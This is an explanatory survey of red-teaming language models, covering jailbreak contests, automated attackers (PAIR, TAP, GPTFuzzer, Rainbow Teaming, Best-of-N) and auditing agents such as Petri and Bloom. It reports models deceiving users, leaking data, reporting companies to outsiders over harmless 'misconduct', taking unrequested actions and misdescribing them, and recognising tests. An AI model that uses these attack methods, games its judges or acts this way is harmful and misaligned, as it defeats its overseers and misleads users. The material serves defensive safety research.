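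The average number of successes per person can be misleading too. In the hidden-action contest, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the successes, or about 150 each, compared with two or three each for everyone else.

Attack success rates from a single contest can be accurate and still differ widely, depending on how they are calculated. In the 2025 agent contest, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues report an average of 12.7%, because they divide by user sessions, which can presumably contain several attempts. They also report that each model eventually failed on 100% of the behaviours.

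Counting scenarios instead of attempts also narrows the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini failed 17 times as often per attempt, but contestants broke it in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Claude in 13, a ratio of less than three. The comparison by scenario is probably more relevant to someone defending against a single determined attacker.

Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of the scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 35% did. Claude therefore seems closer to model B, which fails reliably in a few places, than to model A, which fails rarely everywhere. But contestants didn't divide their attempts evenly between scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

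### Attacks that work on other models

A large collection of successful attacks lets researchers test whether an attack that breaks one model also breaks others. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on all 13 models and two more.

Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Another possibility is that the people who broke Claude were the most skilled and would have written better attacks for any model. The contest results don't show which explanation is right, and the comparison includes only 44 attacks that had beaten Claude.

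Contestants could also adapt an attack from one model to the next during the contest, which may make attacks seem more transferable than they are. The success rate on the whole collection depends on which attacks it contains. It includes 344 that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a model that resists those tricks has an advantage.

Many successful attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model. This would be expected if the attacks had an elicitation probability well below 1, because some of the recorded successes would be lucky. The contest judged most attacks only once, so it must also have missed some that would have worked on another try.

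A large crowd is more likely to include someone with an unusually good idea. The researchers found 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 came from one person and presented the conversation as a simulation. The researchers might have concluded that no single trick worked so widely if they had seen only the other 463 contestants' attacks.

### What the prizes reward

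The 2025 agent contest had $171,800 in prizes, with awards for the most successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Gray Swan also rewarded beginners for their first success and people who found models refusing harmless requests. It paid 161 people in all and offered the top ten fast-tracked job interviews.

A prize for the most successes encourages people to repeat a trick that works. In the hidden-action contest, the organisers removed duplicate attacks only if the text was identical, so a version with one changed letter could count again. This may help explain why successes on each model rose steadily with the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues take the rise as a sign that even the strongest models remain vulnerable under sustained attack, but the rise doesn't show that contestants kept finding new weaknesses at the same rate.

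Contestants also search for weaknesses in the judge. In the 2025 contest, one task was to make an agent speak French when its instructions forbade it. One contestant had it repeat "week-end", which is a French word, 100 times, and that was enough French to satisfy the automatic judge. Another task was to make a sales agent overcharge for insulin on purpose. A contestant convinced the agent that the insulin was ten times stronger than usual, so it charged ten times the price and treated that price as within the rules. Zou and colleagues count both as false alarms, and recommend stronger judges and more testing of the success criteria before a contest begins.

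Organisers can use prizes to encourage variety instead. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest with 621 registered participants and 370,724 submissions. Each level combined a scenario, a model and a defence. Teams earned bonus points for being among the first to solve a level, and for solving levels that few others could. The organisers of the 2024 DEF CON event asked for flaws that the model's published description didn't mention, as the winner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. The grand prize was for the best single submission, so submitting the same flaw repeatedly would not have helped anyone win it.

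The library would learn more about its chatbot if it paid testers only for new kinds of failure, though they would find fewer invented books. If it paid for every invented book, testers would probably submit two hundred questions about sequels.

Incentives also make it harder to tell why nobody broke a particular target. Contestants found no successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios. They may have tried hard and failed, but they could change models and scenarios at any time, and some may have moved on to easier targets.

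## Test cases written by language models

Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had an attacker language model write half a million questions for a target model. The target answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive replies. By comparison, the human-written conversations in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data open with 2,598 different questions.

The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was the same model with a different prompt. The researchers trained the classifier, a much smaller version of Gopher, on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, so it had learned what counts as offensive indirectly from people. Nobody had to write the questions, and nobody had to read a reply unless the classifier had flagged it.

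### Four ways to write a question

Perez and colleagues tried four ways of getting questions out of the attacker.

In *zero-shot generation*, the attacker's prompt contains no examples. The researchers gave it only the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1. They cut off its output after the first question mark and repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions. The heading doesn't mention offence, and most of the questions were small talk about work, family or hobbies.

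*Stochastic few-shot generation* puts five of the zero-shot questions into the list before the attacker continues it. A program draws them at random but favours those that worked. If r is the classifier's probability that the reply to a question was offensive, the chance of drawing that question is proportional to

e^(r/T).

The researchers set the temperature, T, to 0.1, which makes a question with r = 0.9 about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with r = 0.1. At T = 1, it would be only about twice as likely.

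*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the attacker further on the zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies. The researchers made only one training pass over these questions, because more training would have made the attacker's output less varied.

In *reinforcement learning*, the attacker writes a question, receives a reward, and adjusts itself so that questions with high rewards become more likely. The reward here was −ln(1 − r), which is 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 3.0 when r is 0.95. Training began from the fine-tuned attacker, with a penalty for drifting away from it. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, was

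L = α × KL(attacker ‖ starting model) + (1 − α) × L_RL.

L_RL goes down as the attacker writes questions that earn more reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker's probabilities for the next token have moved from those of the starting model. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms, and the researchers tried values of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

### What the questions found

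The zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, or in 18,444 cases, compared with 11.7%, or about 300 cases, for the human-written questions. A low success rate matters much less when questions are very easy to generate. The classifier probably mislabeled some of the 18,444 replies as offensive.

The table gives the results for each method. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences a question shares with the other questions from the same method, so a higher score means less variety.

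| Method | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Written by people | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

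About 36% of the questions that crowdworkers wrote were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions. The crowdworkers often provoked the chatbot with an insult or a slur, while the zero-shot attacker mostly found polite questions that still drew offensive replies. These failures belong to different threat models. A library might tolerate a chatbot that is rude to someone who has been baiting it, but not one that insults a patron who asked about its hobbies.

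But the difference wasn't entirely due to whether a person or a model wrote the questions. When the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter attacker and lowered T to 0.001, 36.1% of its questions were offensive too. The chatbot's replies are better evidence that the two methods complement each other. Of the 100 phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, 37 appeared nowhere in the human-written data.

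The researchers could trace some of the failures to their source. The chatbot repeatedly told a joke about dyslexia, which they found 546 times in Gopher's training data. A developer could remove the joke before training the next model.

In 1,709 replies to the same half a million questions, the chatbot also repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data, sometimes because it had been asked for a favourite quotation. To look for leaked contact details, the researchers only had to change the heading of the list to request questions about a person's phone number. Out of 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a phone number, including one in which the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own. A simple pattern-matching rule could find the numbers, so this test didn't depend on an offensiveness classifier.

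Perez and colleagues also had the attacker hold whole conversations with the chatbot. The more of the chatbot's earlier replies were offensive, the more likely its next reply was to be offensive. They concluded that a product should end such conversations early.

### Why success costs variety

With α at 0.3, the attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot often gave a creepy answer when asked what it would do if it were invisible, and the attacker had learned to keep asking. This is a real weakness, but rewording the same question many times doesn't reveal others.

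The attacker's training rewarded each successful attack but gave no extra reward for finding a second weakness, so the attacker got the most reward by repeating its most effective attack.

The KL penalty pulls in the other direction. If training worked perfectly, the probability of a question x would end up proportional to

p₀(x) × e^(R(x) × (1 − α)/α),

where p₀(x) is its probability under the starting model and R(x) its average reward. Take two questions that the starting model is equally likely to write, one with r = 0.95 and the other with r = 0.5. With α at 0.4, the attacker would write the better question about 32 times as often as the other. With α at 0.3, it would do so about 215 times as often. Real training only approximates this, but it shows why a modest change in α can turn a varied attacker into a repetitive one. It also shows the weakness of the penalty, which keeps the attacker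 close to its old habits and does nothing to send it somewhere new.

Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, repeated the experiment with small public models. Their best attacker drew offensive replies 68.9% of the time, but 83% of its lines contained the same sexual word. That word was already common in the few-shot questions they had used for fine-tuning, so each stage of training probably amplified patterns from the one before. An attacker they trained from zero-shot questions stayed much more varied but drew offensive replies only 4.2% of the time.

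### Paying for novelty

If the attacker repeats itself because repetition pays, an obvious remedy is to pay less for it. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, borrowed this idea from research on robots and video games, where a program that only repeats what has worked may never find anything better. Their attacker is trained to maximise the average of

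R(y) − β × KL − λ_E × log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x).

R(y) is the toxicity score a classifier gives the target's reply y. The KL penalty keeps the questions close to natural language. π(x) is the attacker's probability of writing question x, and the term with log π(x) rewards the attacker for being less predictable. The novelty rewards are B₁, which goes down when the question shares word sequences with questions the attacker wrote earlier in training, and B₂, which goes down when the question resembles them in meaning. The other Greek letters are weights the researchers choose.

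For example, an attacker that had already sent the library's chatbot questions about 500 sequels would earn little novelty reward for the next one. Eventually, a question about translations would earn more reward overall, even if it made the chatbot fail slightly less often.

In one test, the attacker added a few words to the beginning of a film review to make the target continue it offensively. It succeeded about as often as an attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its additions were much more varied. Against chatbots that follow instructions, its prompts were more varied and succeeded more often. Hong and colleagues think that offensive replies were harder to find there, so exploring helped the attacker find more. Making the attacker more random, without rewarding novelty, was much less effective.

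The attacker also found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier labeled toxic from Llama 2 7B Chat, for which Meta had reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard test. In one of the paper's examples, the model replied to a question about playing college football by saying that college football isn't a real activity, and the classifier gave this a 51% chance of being toxic. It gave 94% to a reply telling the user that they couldn't become a doctor because the user was a language model. A developer would want to know about these odd, false answers, but few people would call them toxic. If the other replies are similar, the attacker mostly found a weakness in the classifier.

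*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on the attacker's history encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

### Giving the attacker a different goal each time

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used a language model to choose the attack goals and reinforcement learning to train an attacker to achieve them. They divided the task this way because an ordinary language model can easily think of many different things a target might do wrong but is bad at making the target do them, while reinforcement learning is good at causing failures but bad at finding varied ones.

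1. A language model writes a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking the result. One harmless goal is to make the target urge the user to exercise daily, and the question is whether the reply does so.
2. The attacker receives a goal and a plain sample attack, and writes its own.
3. The target replies. Another language model answers the yes-or-no question, and its probability of "yes" is the success score.
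4. The attacker learns whether it succeeded and has to write a different attack for the same goal. In training it makes five attempts per goal.

The reward for each attempt is a product:

R = R_success × R_similarity × R_diversity × R_length.

R_similarity applies only to the first attempt and is higher when the attack stays close to the sample. The samples differ from each other, so this makes attacks for different goals differ too. R_diversity applies to later attempts and is higher when an attack differs from all the earlier ones for that goal. R_length discourages long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise raise its diversity score by adding irrelevant text. The researchers multiplied the terms so that a low score on any of them would lower the total sharply. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for diversity gets only 0.09, whereas an average would give it 0.5.

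Two attacks can use the same trick on different topics, so in one version the researchers removed the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflects its goal. They compared only the rest, which they call the attack's style. By this measure, a request for a satirical article about sequels would be nearly the same attack as a request for one about translations.

They tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, using OpenAI's moderation classifier to identify unsafe replies. Higher values of both variety scores in the table indicate more variety.

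| Attacker | Success rate | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one sample attack | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one attempt per goal | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Same, rewarded for variety of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

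The attackers with generated goals succeeded somewhat less often, but their attacks were much more varied. The researchers trained each attacker three times, and the results differed considerably between runs, especially with curiosity rewards. They also looked at the attacks and thought the ones from the curiosity method were fairly uniform, regardless of their variety score.

These success rates count any unsafe reply, even one unrelated to the goal. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the target had done what the goal described, the attackers with several attempts had succeeded only 3% of the time, and the one with a single attempt per goal 15%. This probably happened because R_success, for this test, was the average of the goal's own score and the moderation classifier's score, so an attacker could ignore the goal and still get half the maximum score. Multiplying these two scores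 as well might have prevented this, but it would also have made the reward harder to get.

The method did better on indirect prompt injection. There, the same reply may be right for one user and wrong for another, so no general classifier can judge success, and the only measure was each goal's own question. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time and the best trained one 42%. Beutel and colleagues believed theirs was the first automated method for red teaming this kind of attack. They warned that an attacker trained against an automatic judge may learn to fool the judge instead of breaking the target.

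### Wrong answers instead of harmful ones

Some work from 2025 and 2026 uses language models as attackers without training them for the purpose, and has them look for other failures. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) tests for unfaithful answers, which depart from the text they are supposed to be based on but can still be polite and harmless.

The attacker reads a passage and writes three questions about it, one of which is meant to mislead. For a passage about the Normans, it might ask how their origins in southern France influenced their architecture, though they didn't come from southern France. The target sees the passage and the question. Three judge models then compare its answer with the passage, and a majority vote decides whether the answer is faithful. The researchers repeated this for 500 passages and several combinations of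 attacker and target.

Misleading questions increased the attack success rate by up to 7.9%, a small effect compared with the results for offensive replies, perhaps partly because the target was given the correct information. The attacker also never received the target's answers. Alotaibi and colleagues chose this design to avoid feedback that might artificially inflate the success rate. But real users see the replies and can rephrase their questions, so a higher rate from an adaptive attacker wouldn't necessarily be artificial.

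They also found that simple format limits, such as a maximum length, made unfaithful output up to 30% less common. This may be partly because shorter summaries contain fewer claims that could be wrong. The judges had more trouble with answers that were misleading but didn't directly contradict the passage.

### Agents that write whole scenarios

A single question is a poor test of whether a model would deceive someone during a long task, so the tester has to invent a scenario with an employer, some files, and a reason to lie. Because this can take a lot of work by hand, developers have begun to use *auditing agents*, language models that create the scenario and play every part in it except that of the model being tested.

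Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool of this kind. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, called a seed instruction. Another language model, the auditor, then writes instructions for the model being tested (the target), plays the user, and makes up the results whenever the target uses a tool. The auditor chooses each step based on the target's last reply, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user and self-preservation. The judge must quote relevant passages before writing its summary, which makes it less likely to invent details.

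Suppose the library wants to know whether its chatbot flatters people. The seed might describe a patron who has written a bad novel and wants the library to buy fifty copies. The auditor writes some of the novel, gives the target a tool for ordering books, and prompts it to assess the novel. If the target politely replies that the book needs work, the auditor can go back and have the patron mention that he quit his job to write it.

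Early auditors stopped too soon or kept pushing after a refusal instead of going back to try another approach. They also asked leading questions. In a test of whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, an auditor might ask whether any authorities ought to know, which would instead test whether the model responds to a suggestion. Anthropic improved the auditor's instructions but says such problems still occur.

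Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, using five models in turn as auditor and judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had roughly the best results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at what Anthropic called concerning rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also much less likely than other models to flatter users to the point of encouraging their delusions. Anthropic was comparing its own model with competitors' models, and it found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family. Averaging over judges from three companies reduces this bias, but two of the five judges were Claude models.

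Anthropic placed models in fictional companies, gave them routine work, and hid evidence of misconduct among the files. Some models reported the company to outsiders, sometimes even when the "misconduct" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water into the sea. The models seem to have reacted partly to a story in which an employee uncovers a secret, and not only to the harm involved. This behavior would have been hard to discover with a list of questions.

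The scores are useful for comparing models but mean little by themselves, because they depend on which scenarios the researchers include. Suppose ten of the 111 scenarios give a model a reason to deceive, and it gets the maximum score of 1 for deception in five of them and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 0.045. If the researchers add 70 scenarios with no reason to deceive, the average falls to 0.028, though the model hasn't changed.

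Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit, in May 2026. Anthropic therefore no longer controls a test that it also uses to compare itself with its rivals. Petri 3.0, released at the same time, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately.

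### Measuring one behaviour

Petri is mainly for discovery. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for measurement. The researcher names one behaviour, and Bloom writes scenarios to test for it and estimates how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is. According to Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, the process has four automated stages. In the first two, one agent interprets the researcher's description and any sample transcripts, and another comes up with scenarios.

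One reason to generate tests is that fixed ones go out of date. Anthropic points out that an old test can end up in a new model's training data, or become so easy that it no longer measures what it was meant to.

Gupta and colleagues published Bloom results for four behaviours in 16 models. Storyboard18's *Anthropic launches Bloom to study real-world AI behaviour* lists the behaviours as delusional sycophancy, long-term sabotage under instructions, self-preservation, and a model's bias in favour of itself. Bloom's scores correlated strongly with human labels and reliably distinguished ordinary models from models deliberately trained to misbehave. The second check is useful because researchers know the right answer in advance, but a model trained to misbehave may do so more openly than one whose misbehaviour was unintended.

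Bloom's rates still come from scenarios that a language model made up, so the library could use the rates to compare two chatbots but not to predict how often either would flatter patrons.

### When the target recognises the test

An invented company can be unconvincing if its files are too tidy or its incriminating memo is too easy to find. A capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than in real use. Anthropic suspected this had happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and warned that the model's scores for behaviours such as self-preservation were probably slight underestimates.

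Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes meant to make the scenarios more believable. A second model, the realism classifier, checks each message from the auditor before the target sees it, and sends it back for a rewrite if it seems implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions with more specific names and places, and made the opportunities for misconduct less obvious.

Some clues have to stay, because an auditor can't find out whether a model would misuse authority without giving it some, even if that looks suspicious. The classifier should therefore remove only avoidable clues, such as a user who doesn't talk like a real person or a tool that gives inconsistent results. Anthropic admits that the boundary isn't always clear.

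Among the Claude models, the two changes together reduced how often the model recognised the test by a median of 47.3%. New seed instructions alone reduced it by 21.7%, and the classifier alone by 37.2%. These are relative reductions, so a model that had recognised 20% of the tests would recognise about 10.5% with both changes. The figures cover only cases where the model stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. Anthropic expects unstated recognition to fall as well but has no firm evidence of how much.

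The updated tool has 181 seed instructions. In its January 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had asked for and misdescribing them when questioned. Statements that the model was being tested were more frequent in Gemini 3 Pro's output than in Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but still much less frequent than in the output of recent Claude models.

For most models, the rate of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same when the scenarios became more realistic. This is mildly reassuring, because the rate might have been expected to rise if models had been hiding bad behaviour when they recognised the tests. But the changes may also have partly offset any increase by making opportunities to misbehave harder to notice. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the better-hidden opportunities. Several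 models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative in the new scenarios, possibly only because they never noticed the incriminating memo.

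## Automated prompt mutation and search

Perez and colleagues improved their attacker by training it on its successes. A tester can also leave the attacker model as it is and improve the prompts. A program changes a prompt, sends it to the target, scores the reply, and builds on the changed prompt if it did well.

Most of these methods are versions of one loop:

```
archive = seed prompts with their scores
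while queries remain in the budget:
    parent    = select(archive)
    candidate = mutate(parent)
    reply     = target(candidate)
    score     = judge(candidate, reply)
    if keep(candidate, score):
        add candidate to archive
return archive
```

*Seed prompts* are the starting points, which people often write by hand. A *mutation operator* is a rule or instruction that turns one prompt into a variant. The *archive* holds the prompts worth building on, and the *budget* limits how many queries the program can send to the target. If the library used this loop to look for invented books, a seed might be "recommend a novel about lighthouses", and one operator might add a publication year.

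Automated prompt mutation comes from *fuzzing*, which software testers have used since 1990. A fuzzer feeds altered inputs to a program and keeps any that crash it or reach new parts of its code. Crashes are easy to detect, but a chatbot doesn't crash when it makes up a book that doesn't exist, so prompt mutation also needs a judge to decide whether each response is a failure.

The best mutation operator depends on the task. In Khandelwal's study, adding a misleading detail produced the final failure in 9 of the 20 reasoning and tool-use tasks and in none of the 10 instruction-following tasks. Rewording did so in 4 of the instruction-following tasks and in none of the others. The program usually reused whichever operator had worked best so far, so these counts partly reflect early luck. Every task eventually produced a failure, so the number of tries is more informative than the success rate.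 Instruction-following tasks took 2.4 tries on average, while the others took 1.1.

Another of Khandelwal's operators adds a requirement that conflicts with the original request. For example, if a patron asks for exactly three novels, the operator might add a request for a fourth. No reply can meet both requirements, so a recorded failure is very weak evidence of a flaw in the model.

### Fuzzing a template

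In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied fuzzing to jailbreak templates, reusable texts with a gap for any harmful question. They began with 77 templates that people had posted online. Their program, later known as LLM-Fuzzer, used ChatGPT to create new templates in five ways: writing one in a similar style, merging two, adding text to the beginning of one, shortening one, or rewording one. The program kept a new template in its archive if the template worked on at least one question.

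The program has to choose between templates that have done well and templates it has hardly tried. One common rule gives each template the score

r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where r̄ is the template's average success, n is how often the program has selected it, N is the number of rounds so far, and c sets how much to favour untried templates. After 100 rounds with c = 0.5, a template with an average of 0.5 over 49 selections scores 0.71. One with an average of 0.1 after a single selection scores 1.17, so the program tries that one next.

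Yu and colleagues found that this rule could still spend too long on one family of templates. Their version arranges templates in a family tree, sometimes returns to an older template, and gives less credit to long lines of descent. With a budget of 50,000 queries against Llama 2 7B Chat, it produced a template that worked on 60% of 100 questions, compared with 55% for the simpler rule and 37% for choosing templates at random.

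The best human-written template worked on only 20% of the questions. Part of that difference comes from selection, because the program tested about 500 new templates on the same questions and reported the best, while people supplied 77. A second test avoided this problem by using 100 new questions and models the program had never attacked. The five best templates together still worked on more than 90% of the questions for Claude 2 and more than 60% for GPT-4.

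The researchers also tested the program on the 46 questions for which all 77 original templates had failed against Llama 2, allowing up to 500 queries per question. The program succeeded on all 46 when it started from the five best templates, taking about 22 queries on average. It still succeeded on 21 when it started only from templates that had never worked on any question. Training a model to resist a known template may therefore leave it vulnerable to close variants of that template.

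The new templates often resembled the old ones, which Yu and colleagues list as a limitation. *PAPILLON* (2024) instead starts with an empty archive and uses its mutation operators to generate the first templates.

### Revising a prompt after each reply

A fuzzer records whether a template worked but doesn't use what the target wrote. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) describe PAIR, which shows an attacker model the target's reply. The attacker writes a prompt for one base request, reads the reply and the judge's score, explains what might work better, and tries again in a new conversation with the target. If the library's chatbot correctly denied that a novel had a sequel, the attacker might next claim to have seen the sequel in a shop.

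The researchers ran 30 attacker conversations per request, each with up to three prompts, for a maximum of 90 queries. They found that many short conversations generally worked better than a few long ones.

PAIR's reported number of queries per success includes only the searches that succeeded. The last column of the table also includes failed searches, assuming that each used all 90 queries.

| Target | Successes on 100 requests | Queries per success, as reported | Queries per success, with failed searches |
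|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88 | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73 | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4 | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0 | none | no success in 9,000 |

The reported search effort, which excludes failed searches, makes Llama 2 look about twice as hard to break as GPT-4. Including failed searches raises that to about 18 times as hard. However, the judge, Llama Guard, missed 47% of the jailbreaks in a check against human labels, so some searches counted as failures may have produced a harmful reply.

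Gradient-based token search uses the target model's weights to select which tokens to swap. The best-known version, GCG, used about 256,000 queries per request in the same study.

### Branching and pruning

PAIR follows each line of attack separately, even if it is going badly. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, let the attacker branch out and drop weak branches. Each round of their method, called TAP, has four steps:

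1. The attacker writes several variants of each prompt it is working on.
2. An evaluator model discards the variants that seem unlikely to work, such as those that have drifted away from the base request.
3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores the replies. If one counts as a success, the search ends.
4. Otherwise, only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round.

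*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) adds invented identities to TAP, which it describes as a *beam search*, a search that keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step. If the attacker writes four variants of every prompt, one prompt grows into 1,024 after five rounds without pruning. Keeping only the ten best after each round limits the next round to 40.

On GPT-4, TAP succeeded for 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, while the best earlier method succeeded for 60% with an average of 37.7 queries. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP with each part removed in turn, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The success rate fell from 84% to 48% when the attacker wrote only one variant at a time. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries.

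These averages count only queries to the target. The attacker still has to write the prompts that the evaluator discards, so pruning saves less computing time than the query counts suggest. Pruning helps most when queries to the target are expensive, or when the target's owner would notice a large number of them.

### Keeping the best prompt of every kind

PAIR and TAP stop once they find an attack for the request they were given, and running them longer would mostly produce more attacks for that same request. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) instead sort prompts into a grid and keep the best prompt in each cell. In their main experiments, the rows were ten kinds of harm and the columns were ten styles of attack. Researchers call this *quality-diversity search* because each prompt is compared only with others in its cell.

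Suppose the library's chatbot also recommends articles, and the library wants to know when the chatbot invents a citation. The grid has two topics, birds and canals, and two request sizes, one article and five articles. A prompt's score is the share of its ten replies that contain an invented citation. All the scores in this example are hypothetical.

At the start, three cells have a prompt and the fourth is empty. In round 1, the program takes "List five articles about birds" as the parent and picks the empty cell as the destination. The mutation operator changes the topic and makes it more specific, producing "List five articles about our town's canal." Six of the ten replies contain an invented citation, so the prompt enters the cell with a score of 0.6.

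In round 2, the program picks the new canal prompt as the parent and the lowest-scoring cell, the one for one article about birds, as the destination. The operator produces "Find an article about our town's swifts", which scores 0.4 and replaces the old prompt in that cell.

| Cell | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, one article | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Birds, five articles | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
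| Canals, one article | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Canals, five articles | empty | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The words "our town's" seem to have helped, and the second round reused them in another part of the grid. A search that kept only the best prompt would have discarded the swift question, because 0.4 is lower than 0.6. Each prompt got only ten replies, so some of the winners may have been lucky. The library should test the final four prompts again with fresh replies.

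Unlike in this example, the judge model in Rainbow Teaming compares the target's replies to the old and new prompts and picks the less safe reply. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred this to a score because once a prompt reached the top of a fixed scale, no better prompt could replace it.

After 2,000 iterations, 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid drew unsafe replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, as judged by GPT-4. The rate was about the same for Llama 3 8B and was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The program rejected any new prompt that was too similar to its parent. Without this filter, the rate on Llama 2 rose to 99%, but the same few tricks filled many cells.

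The choice of cells limits what the search can find. If the grid has no column for questions about translations, the search may discard one that works moderately well. The method is also less suited to causing a particular failure. When the researchers tested it on 100 specific behaviours, it succeeded on 41 according to Llama Guard but only 7 according to another classifier.

The grid provides varied examples for retraining. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,200 of its prompts, paired with safe replies. On 300 held-back prompts, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, the rate reached 39%. The retraining had helped, but a developer who tested only the held-back prompts would have thought the problem almost solved.

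*RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several prompts in each cell. It collected 10,418 different prompts against one model, Ministral, compared with 100 for the original method. Its average success rate on HarmBench was 81.1% across twelve models, most of them open.

### Four success rates for one model

Three of these studies attacked Llama 2 7B Chat, and one of them also tried GCG. Their success rates range from 2% to 92%.

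| Method | Budget | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | About 256,000 queries per request | Requests with a success | 2% |
| PAIR | Up to 90 queries per request | Requests with a success | 4% |
| GPTFuzzer | 50,000 queries for 100 requests | Requests on which the best template works | 60% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2,000 iterations | Successful prompts in the final grid | 92% |

GCG had by far the largest budget per request and the lowest success rate, so budget doesn't explain the differences. PAIR and GCG had to elicit behaviours that somebody else had chosen, whereas Rainbow Teaming had the much easier task of filling each cell with whatever worked. The studies also used different judges and may have used different system prompts. When Samvelyan and colleagues added a system prompt that stressed safety, Rainbow Teaming's success rate dropped from 92% to 51%.

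The model dates from 2023, so none of these rates says much about chatbots in use today.

### Random changes and many tries

Best-of-N jailbreaking involves hardly any search, because no try uses the results of earlier ones. A program makes small random changes to a request, such as altering some of its letters, and sends the changed version to the model. It repeats this, starting from the original request each time, until one version works or it has made N tries.

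A tester who has stored M replies to versions of one request, k of them failures by the target, doesn't need to run new tests to see how success depends on N. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact formula for the chance that N of the stored replies, picked at random, include at least one failure:

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N).

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 2 of 100 stored replies are failures, ten tries will include at least one failure 19% of the time. Averaging this probability over all requests gives the attack success rate. That rate describes an attacker's chances only if the tries differ. If an attack always makes the same change and the target always gives the same reply, ten tries are no more likely to succeed than one.

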